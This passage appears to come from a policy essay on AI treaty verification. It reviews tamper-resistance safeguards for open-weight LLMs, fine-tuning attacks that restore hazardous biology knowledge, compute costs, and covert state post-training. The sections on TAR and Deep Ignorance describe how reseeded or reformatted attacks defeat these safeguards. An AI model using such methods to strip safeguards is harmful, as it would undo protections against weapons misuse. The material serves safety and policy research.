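The best-known early method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts with a finished model and first disrupts the model's internal processing of text on a dangerous subject. The trainer then simulates attacks. In each of 750 rounds, the trainer fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker might, measures how much knowledge has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The adjustments minimize a weighted sum:

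λ₁ × (knowledge recovered by the simulated attack) + λ₂ × (damage to other abilities)

For biology, λ₁ was four times λ₂.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Random guessing would score 25 percent. On the biology questions, the original model scored 70.5 percent and the TAR version 28.1 percent. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR version averaged 35.2 percent, while models with other safeguards averaged 61 to 66 percent. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

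An average over 26 attacks is the wrong measure for a treaty, because a state needs only one attack that works. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random seed. In the original tests, two of these attacks failed completely and the third recovered part of the knowledge. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored above 60 percent, close to the model's score before TAR. A second safeguard, RepNoise, failed in much the same way.

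One version of TAR seemed to have almost none of the tested knowledge when testers used the standard question format, but it scored above 45 percent when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. A later version fixed this problem but often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Both versions scored below 5 percent on school arithmetic, compared with 74 percent for the original model.

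At the time, TAR's developers claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but their revised paper claims hundreds. A later survey, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), similarly found that developers of such safeguards often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps.

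### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Fine-tuning cannot bring back knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They compiled a list of terms from papers on subjects related to biological threats, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The stronger filter removed all flagged documents, between 8 and 9.5 percent of the total. A milder one used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used in training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

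They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid another safeguard.

Filtering doesn't always work this well. Casper and colleagues note that it appeared ineffective in gpt-oss, and that developers rarely publish enough about their filters to explain such differences. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to produce abuse.

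### Stronger methods and a serious objection in 2026

Later work has made filtering more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserves more useful knowledge, and reports that the method becomes more effective as models grow. It also warns that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses.

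Developers can also keep dangerous material in the training data but confine what the model learns from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) assigns a subject to a dedicated set of parameters during pretraining, then sets those parameters to zero. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) isolated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language in one 800-million-parameter model. Removing a subject this way held up better against malicious fine-tuning than trying to erase it after training.

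The largest measured improvement over filtering comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). The method filters the data and, every 50 pretraining steps, adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and measured how many tokens of fine-tuning a model needed before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Their method required 3 times as many tokens as filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as many at 1 billion. Some of this advantage faded under longer attacks. By the end of the longest one, the method did no better on medical questions than token-level filtering.

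In October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) questioned whether these experiments measure what they appear to. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they retested a filtered and an unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. After a short attack of 293 updates, the filtered model answered 58.5 percent of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9 percent. But an adjustment that took little compute and left the filtered model's outputs unchanged raised its score after the attack to 69.3 percent. A similar adjustment made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

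Rosati and colleagues also proved that having little dangerous information in a model doesn't by itself guarantee slow recovery. They constructed an example that contains none and still recovers in a single step. Their experiment shows that a count of steps may be a poor measure of how much knowledge a model lacks. But it was far shorter than the original experiment and used only three runs per condition, so it doesn't show that the filtered model would have failed under the longer attack.

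### How far the results fall short of a treaty's limits

Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The attack on *Deep Ignorance* took 17 hours on two H200 chips. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could in principle perform the same number of operations in 13 minutes. The last column below shows how far each result is from the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft first requires a report.

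| Safeguard | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | FLOP | Shortfall against 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone, tested by Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Failed at 100,000 | 6 × 10^14 | 16 million times |
| DETER | 1 billion | Failed at 2.1 million | 1.3 × 10^16 | 770,000 times |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Still resisting at 305 million | 1.3 × 10^19 | 790 times |

Filtering looks thousands of times stronger in *Deep Ignorance* than in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. The models differed in size, but the studies' different definitions of when filtering has failed probably matter more. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the filtered model had to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which is much easier than answering expert questions about biological threats, the test in *Deep Ignorance*. If a treaty let developers choose the test, they could pick one that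 showed as much resistance as they wanted.

Larger models might close part of the gap. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that safeguards need to improve greatly or become disproportionately harder to break as models grow, and notes that nobody had published measurements of how that difficulty changes with model size. Glarou and Jaggi have since published some. Between their smallest and largest models, parameters increased ninefold and the compute needed to break the safeguard increased 49-fold. If that trend continued to a trillion parameters, an attack would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, only a fifth of the monitoring limit. This extrapolation is weak because it rests on four small models, and larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

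The essay also points out that no safeguard can force a state to use more compute than it would take to train the same model without the safeguard. The *Deep Ignorance* models each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to pretrain, so a state with 10^23 FLOP of hidden compute could train four unfiltered ones. For the 40-billion-parameter model from earlier examples, 10^23 FLOP is about 3 percent of pretraining compute. The *Deep Ignorance* models withstood fine-tuning equal to 0.06 percent of theirs. Measured as a share of pretraining, the gap is a factor of about 50, which seems less hopeless, although nobody has shown that resistance grows in proportion to pretraining compute.

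Data could be a bigger obstacle than compute. The WMDP collection used to attack *Deep Ignorance* has only about 24,000 documents, and its makers reported spending over $200,000 on the datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely dangerous collections to be harder to assemble. The difficulty should deter a small group more than a government with its own weapons laboratory.

A safeguard that withstands a fixed attack budget also protects less as training becomes cheaper. The essay combines annual improvements of threefold in methods and 1.4-fold in hardware performance per dollar. On those figures, a safeguard must cost over $700,000 to break today if it is to cost at least $10,000 to break in three years. The essay puts the cost of the attack on *Deep Ignorance* at about $200.

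### A license for open release

Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't mean that nobody can open the safe. A treaty could license the release of model weights on similar terms, by specifying the compute, documents and methods available to the testers and the level of ability they must fail to give the model.

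The compute budget should match what a state could plausibly hide, which is at least 10^23 FLOP and perhaps several times more, plus a margin for better methods. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, a model that must resist 10^23 FLOP for three years has to resist 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP today. That is three-quarters of the compute used to pretrain the 40-billion-parameter model, and no known safeguard comes close to resisting that much. It would make sense to exempt from testing any model that took less compute to train than a state could hide, because the state could build an unprotected equivalent.

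Developers couldn't be the only testers. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The treaty's technical body could run the tests with experts from rival countries, who would have a strong reason to find weaknesses. At $3 per H100-hour, one fine-tuning attack with 10^23 FLOP would cost about $84,000 under MIRI's optimistic assumptions about chip speed. Running 26 attacks three times each, as Tamirisa and colleagues did on a smaller scale, would cost about $6.5 million, which a large company could afford but many universities could not.

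Realistic tests would themselves be dangerous because they would require documents that neither government wants the other's experts to see. Harmless substitutes such as WMDP avoid this problem, but a model could resist relearning the substitute material and still quickly learn the dangerous material.

If a model failed before release, its developer could retrain it or keep the weights private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes intermediate options, with the degree of openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. For example, the developer could release part of the model for download and run the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers might reconstruct the missing part, and that nobody yet understands how the difficulty of doing so depends on the model's size.

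If a model passed and someone later found an attack that needed fewer resources, the treaty body could remove the model from the list approved for monitored data centers, but this would not affect copies on hidden chips. This is a reason to set the original budget high, and to keep models in limited release while outsiders try to break them.

The license would also have to cover unprotected copies. With modular pretraining, the full model exists before the developer deletes the dangerous part. A company could also filter its public model while keeping an unfiltered one, and its government could then take the unfiltered weights instead of attacking the public version.

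### Old models, new documents and general skills

No license can add tamper resistance to weights people have already downloaded. Under MIRI's caps, this would defeat most of the condition's purpose, because a cheating state could start from an older, unprotected model trained with more compute than any new model is allowed. The condition would make more sense under Plan A, in which developers continue to train stronger models and the old ones eventually become poor starting points.

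Users can also give a model the missing knowledge without training it, by supplying documents during inference, which the treaty would allow. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, largely prevented models from using the passages, but no safeguard they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document may gain little from the model. Human experts use documents better than novices, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large models.

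Programming is harder still to restrict, because a developer can't leave it out of a model that people want to use. Casper and colleagues say filtering may be unable to separate offensive from defensive hacking. The modular approach did isolate a body of cybersecurity text, but cyberattacks also require general skills that filtering would not keep out of a later model. OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for cyberattacks mostly failed because the model lacked such skills, including managing its time and using tools. Automating AI research depends on programming, mathematics and the ability to run long experiments, all of which have many harmless uses. Tamper resistance may therefore become a useful barrier to biological weapons, but it offers little against the path to superintelligence that MIRI most wants to close.

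The attacks that changed a model's weights in the TAR, *Deep Ignorance* and DETER experiments also used only fine-tuning on examples or text. None used RL, which produced many of the largest recent gains in programming.

### The debate over open weights

Even an effective license would restrict the release of open-weight models, which has many supporters. In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology companies signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open weights to open-source software, which outsiders can study and improve and which now supports most of the internet. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead.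 Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* finds open weights attractive because a downloaded model is the only kind that truly belongs to its user, but acknowledges that they remove any chance of keeping a model from criminals.

The comparison with software fails on whether users will switch to a fixed version, which matters most to a treaty. Most users of open-source software want the new version when programmers fix a flaw, but a state that wants a dangerous ability will keep the old model.

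Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied to the letter that it had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, the blogger Sophie would make most American restrictions conditional on a finding of unacceptable risk, perhaps after standardized tests, and hopes that better safeguards will make them unnecessary. Both positions are compatible with a license, but it is harder to settle who bears the burden of proof. With today's methods, a developer of a highly capable model could rarely prove that the model would resist modification by a state, so a strict license would amount to a ban on releasing such models.

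That would leave most countries dependent on companies in the United States or China. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), published in Lawfare, asks whether governments could implement a ban at all and how it would affect digital sovereignty. Other governments might object because they have seen how access can be cut off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that in June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give foreigners access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Nobody could switch off a model that people had already downloaded. Open weights therefore appeal to countries that fear losing access, but they are dangerous to a treaty that may need to withdraw a model. Khawam concludes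 that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control once they publish the weights. A license requirement would therefore have to apply before release.

A treaty could compensate countries that give up open models by guaranteeing them access to closed ones, ideally through more than one supplier. This would also give them a stake in the treaty, though they would have to trust that their access would continue in a crisis.

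China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open models, may be reconsidering its own position. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a commentary from the American think tank CNAS (2026), cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. It also describes the draft export controls that Beijing has since announced as a potential shift. AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Officials in both countries are thus getting used to the idea that releasing a model might require permission. But they have mostly discussed it in terms of national advantage, and an official deciding on those grounds could approve a model that failed a tamper test or block one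 that passed.

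## Whether the cheating state gains a lasting advantage

A state that secretly trained a permitted model might gain little from it, even if inspectors never found the chips. Its rivals have the same open-weight models and could train them in the same way. The violation might also harm the state more than the new ability helped it.

The strategic advantage of cheating depends on how much ability the state gains, how long its rivals lack that ability, and what happens if they find out:

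strategic advantage = *v* × *T* − *p* × *L*

Here *v* is the monthly value of the ability to the state, *T* is the number of months before rivals match it, *p* is the chance that they discover the violation, and *L* is the loss to the state if they do. Nobody can measure *v* or *L* precisely. *L* could be very large, since MIRI's draft allows responses as severe as military force. The state would also lose the benefit of its rivals' restraint if they stopped observing the limits too.

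### Rivals with the same base model and more chips

A rival that suspects cheating can start from the same weights, and it already knows that further training works. It may also have far more chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents, roughly 100,000 times the 260 H100s that could perform 10^23 FLOP of RL in three months.

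The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public estimates of what a state could hide. It estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal in Plan A, and both governments acted competently, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range agrees with Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, in which the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

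The scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the hidden share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, a covert project has 500,000. About 100 million are used for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project has. When readers asked why such a project would take more than ten years to do what an open race would do in one, the AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, also conclude that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

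This argument works well for a race to superintelligence, in which the side with more chips keeps moving ahead. It applies much less to covert post-training, where the state needs a certain amount of compute regardless of how much its rivals have. Even the low end of the estimate, 200,000 chips, is more than 700 times the 260 chips in the example.

Permitted models also keep improving under Plan A, and in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. If covert training brings a compute-equivalent gain of 5 and the effective compute of permitted models triples each year, permitted models would match the covertly trained model in about 18 months, unless the state kept improving it. Under a halt like MIRI's, permitted models would not catch up at all.

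In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A, a critic suggested dismantling the factories that make AI chips. A team member replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little geostrategic advantage under Plan A but might give one if everyone else had stopped, because the covert project could spend a decade improving its methods.

Rivals sometimes catch up by copying. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that three American agencies accuse China-based companies of distilling US frontier models. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, and a state is unlikely to sell access to a model it is hiding, so a secret gain would probably spread more slowly than a commercial one.

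### Why a short lead may be enough

The treaty prevents a compliant rival from catching up. Under MIRI's draft, the rival could not exceed the post-training cap or develop banned methods. To do either, it would have to obtain an exemption or abandon the treaty, and its allies might not find the evidence of cheating strong enough to justify that.

In cyber operations, a lead of a few months could have lasting effects. An intelligence agency could use it to steal documents and gain access to networks, and would keep the documents after its rivals caught up. Biological weapons are similar, because a state might need a model's help only until it had a working design. The formula underestimates the value of such abilities, since most of it comes at the start.

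The secret model would have to be much better than permitted models to give the cheating state a lasting advantage in cyberattacks, because permitted models are already useful to attackers. According to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026), Google has found groups building automated systems that carry out large parts of an intrusion with less human involvement. Defenders can also use permitted models to find and fix flaws. A modest improvement in attack ability might be of little use against a well-defended target but very useful against a hospital or a small government.

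The advantage could last much longer if the secret model improved itself. If the model was good at AI research, the covert project could use it to find better training methods, train a better model with them, and repeat the process. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how leading companies are already working on self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

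Running the AI researchers would take few chips. At 5 to 20 percent utilization, 260 H100s could generate about 160,000 to 650,000 tokens per second with the 40-billion-parameter model from earlier examples, enough to run 3,000 to 13,000 copies at once at 50 tokens per second each. Running that many would leave no chips free for experiments, and an AI researcher that can't run experiments is much less useful. A small project might still discover something, since many of the pretraining techniques Barnett studied took little compute to develop. But according to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), sudden large improvements that work with far less than frontier compute have historically been rare.

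The project could also use other people's discoveries. One of Plan A's authors estimates that 38 percent of progress in AI would leak to covert projects in usable form if companies made their research public, compared with 7 percent under the strictest secrecy. The same author estimates a risk of about 20 percent that a covert project would overtake the open ones or get close enough to force them to act. That figure is a personal judgment about projects far larger than the one in this example, but the author favors the plan.

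### A timeline from secret gain to response

Suppose a year-long covert project gives a state a model with a new ability. The state uses the model unnoticed for six months before an employee tells a foreign intelligence service. The rival government takes three months to confirm the report and one month to decide to respond. It then needs three months to repeat the work from the same base model. With 700 H100-equivalents, the final run of 10^23 FLOP would take about a month at most, so most of the three months goes to preparing tasks and running experiments.

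The state's lead is 6 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 13 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Lead |
|---|---|
| None | 13 months |
| The rival has so many chips that its final run takes no time | 12 months |
| The rival prepared the tasks and method beforehand, so repeating the work takes 1 month | 11 months |
| The rival acts on weaker evidence, so confirmation takes 1 month | 11 months |
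| The employee reports the project halfway through the year of training | 1 month |
| Nobody reports the project | As long as the treaty lasts, if permitted models do not improve |

Most of the cheating state's lead comes from the time it takes to learn of the violation and agree that it happened. The rival's 100,000-fold advantage in chips shortens the lead by a month, while an early report shortens it by a year. These durations are invented, but they would have to be unusual for the rival's compute to be the deciding factor.

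A treaty could shorten the delay before a rival responds by setting out in advance what evidence justifies a response and which responses are allowed. For instance, it could let the rival train a matching model under inspection without leaving the treaty. This would weaken the incentive to cheat, but it would also create a second dangerous model, and a government might exaggerate weak evidence to get permission to train one. Against cyberattacks, the rival might do better to strengthen its defenses, which it can start before it is certain that the other state cheated.

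### Informants and interviews

If the chips are well hidden, the best evidence may come from people. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, passes on a list of ways to monitor AI development without measuring compute, including protecting whistleblowers, espionage, and tracking important researchers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that need the suspected state's approval from those that need little or no access to the state. Inspectors can interview scientists only if the government lets them, but an informant can come forward without its consent.

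The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose that each person has a 1 percent chance of revealing the project in any year, independently of the others. A 200-person project would have an 87 percent chance of leaking within a year, compared with 18 percent for a 20-person project, or 33 percent over two years. A state could also choose its most loyal specialists and watch them closely. Using AI agents for part of the post-training would further reduce the number of people who need to know.

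In the discussion of Plan A, the critic who wanted to dismantle the chip factories thought espionage was over 70 percent likely to uncover a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips. The critic also pointed out that chips tend to fail after about five years, which would hurt such a project if it could not replace them. But a project with a few hundred chips would need far fewer people and might finish long before its hardware wore out.

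Specialists are nevertheless scarce, so other governments might notice if several stopped publishing or changed jobs at once, and could then ask to interview them. Interviews would help most if inspectors could tell when someone was lying, and the AI Futures Project is counting partly on better lie detectors to rule out covert projects by 2040. No government could responsibly base a treaty on lie detectors today. Covert post-training also may not require the most important researchers, since competent engineers can follow published methods.

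Spies do reach AI developers. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in October 2026, whom the FBI then arrested. A government program would presumably screen its staff more carefully than a company does. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because it will flood other channels with noise and disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their sources. That could make human intelligence harder to collect.

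### Tracing a model to its base

A post-trained model usually keeps traces of its base. The two normally divide text into tokens the same way, for example, and may give similar answers to unusual questions. An inspector who has both sets of weights can compare them directly.

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming its base model. By March 20, Moonshot had publicly confirmed that the base was Kimi K2.5, as Willison records. Cursor's further training had probably used more compute than the base model's training, but outsiders still discovered where the model came from.

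But anyone could use Composer 2, while outsiders could not query a model that an intelligence agency kept for itself. Lineage tests would be useful mainly if the state deployed its model more widely, an informant smuggled out the weights, or attackers left a copy on a network they had broken into. Cursor also had much less reason than a cheating state to disguise its model's behavior.

To prove a violation, inspectors would need to show that someone had trained the base model further, and by more than the treaty permits. Identifying the base would not be enough, because the state is allowed to have it. Inspectors might be able to tell from the weights that the model had changed, but not how many FLOP the change took. Their case would be stronger if the model had a forbidden ability that no one could elicit from the base, or if the treaty required states to register all modified models above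 a certain size.

Registration would be a large task. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. If a government has trouble finding out which models its own companies run, inspectors will have more trouble finding a model that a country is hiding.

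### How much certainty a treaty needs

Even good evidence from people and models would leave some doubt about whether a state had cheated, as has always been true in arms control. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the treaty they concluded that year did not cover underground tests.

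A compute treaty could make a similar compromise by restricting large training runs and openly accepting that it can't verify small amounts of post-training. MIRI's draft already does this for runs below 10^22 FLOP. But the 1963 compromise was easier to accept, because another underground test by a state that already had nuclear weapons would rarely have changed the balance of power, whereas a small post-training run might give a state an ability it had never had.

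The International Atomic Energy Agency has a more precise standard. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the agency's core purpose as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. Inspectors must notice that enough material for a weapon is missing before someone can build one, but they don't have to detect the loss of every gram.

For covert post-training, a significant quantity would be the least compute that could give the strongest permitted model a forbidden ability. If that were 10^23 FLOP, and a state could hide 260 H100s, inspectors might have only three months to find them before the final run ended. If it were 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have much longer or a much larger cluster to look for. Negotiators can't define timely detection until someone measures this quantity.

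Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that AI inspectors would lack. *If you can't trust then verify* (2026) recounts that American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile. Model weights, by contrast, can fit on a drive in an employee's pocket. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, applies the lessons of nuclear verification especially to AI development that relies on thousands of chips, where the comparison is much closer.

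More intrusive checks would reduce the uncertainty but create other problems. Interviews with specialists could reveal military secrets, and Daley argues that better AI tools for analyzing inspection data would also let inspectors infer more of what they were not supposed to learn. Domestic opponents of the treaty could use any remaining doubt to demand still more access. Panda and McKeon stress the opposite danger, that governments unsure of an adversary's abilities plan for the worst. Two governments that each suspected the other of covert post-training might both start doing it as a precaution.

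### The assumptions that decide the answer

Suppose the lead lasts 13 months if a rival discovers the violation. If nobody discovers it, the lead lasts ten years under a complete halt, or 18 months if permitted models keep improving. The table gives the smallest penalty that would deter a state that weighs gains against losses, calculated with the formula for strategic advantage and expressed in months of use of the new ability.

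| Chance of discovery | Complete halt for ten years | Permitted models catch up in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 293 months | 55 months |
| 70% | 64 months | 21 months |
| 95% | 19 months | 14 months |

Deterrence depends on a high chance of discovery under a complete halt, because an undetected gain lasts so long. The chance of discovery matters less under Plan A, since open progress limits what even a perfectly hidden project can gain. This is an advantage of letting permitted models improve, though it has to be weighed against the danger of the improved models.

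The figures also depend on the state believing that the penalty will follow. A government might doubt that its rivals would risk a war over a few hundred chips. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant argued that the United States and China each have an incentive to break any limit, because either could gain power from an AI more capable than the limit allows. Setting a lower limit because AI is dangerous wouldn't remove that incentive. Another participant replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. Leaders who feared advanced AI would have another reason to comply, but they might consider a model trained for cyberattacks safe enough.

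For most abilities, a secret gain probably wouldn't last if permitted models kept improving and rivals were free to respond. Under a strict halt, it could last for years. A gain in cyberattack or biological weapons ability might be used to cause harm before anyone could respond. The most uncertain case is a model that speeds up AI research, because nobody knows how much progress a few hundred chips would allow.

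Beliefs about whether a lead would last could also determine whether there is a treaty at all. Daley thinks mutual monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would become a lasting one. A government that thought it was ahead, and expected a large enough lead to be permanent, would have little reason to accept inspections.
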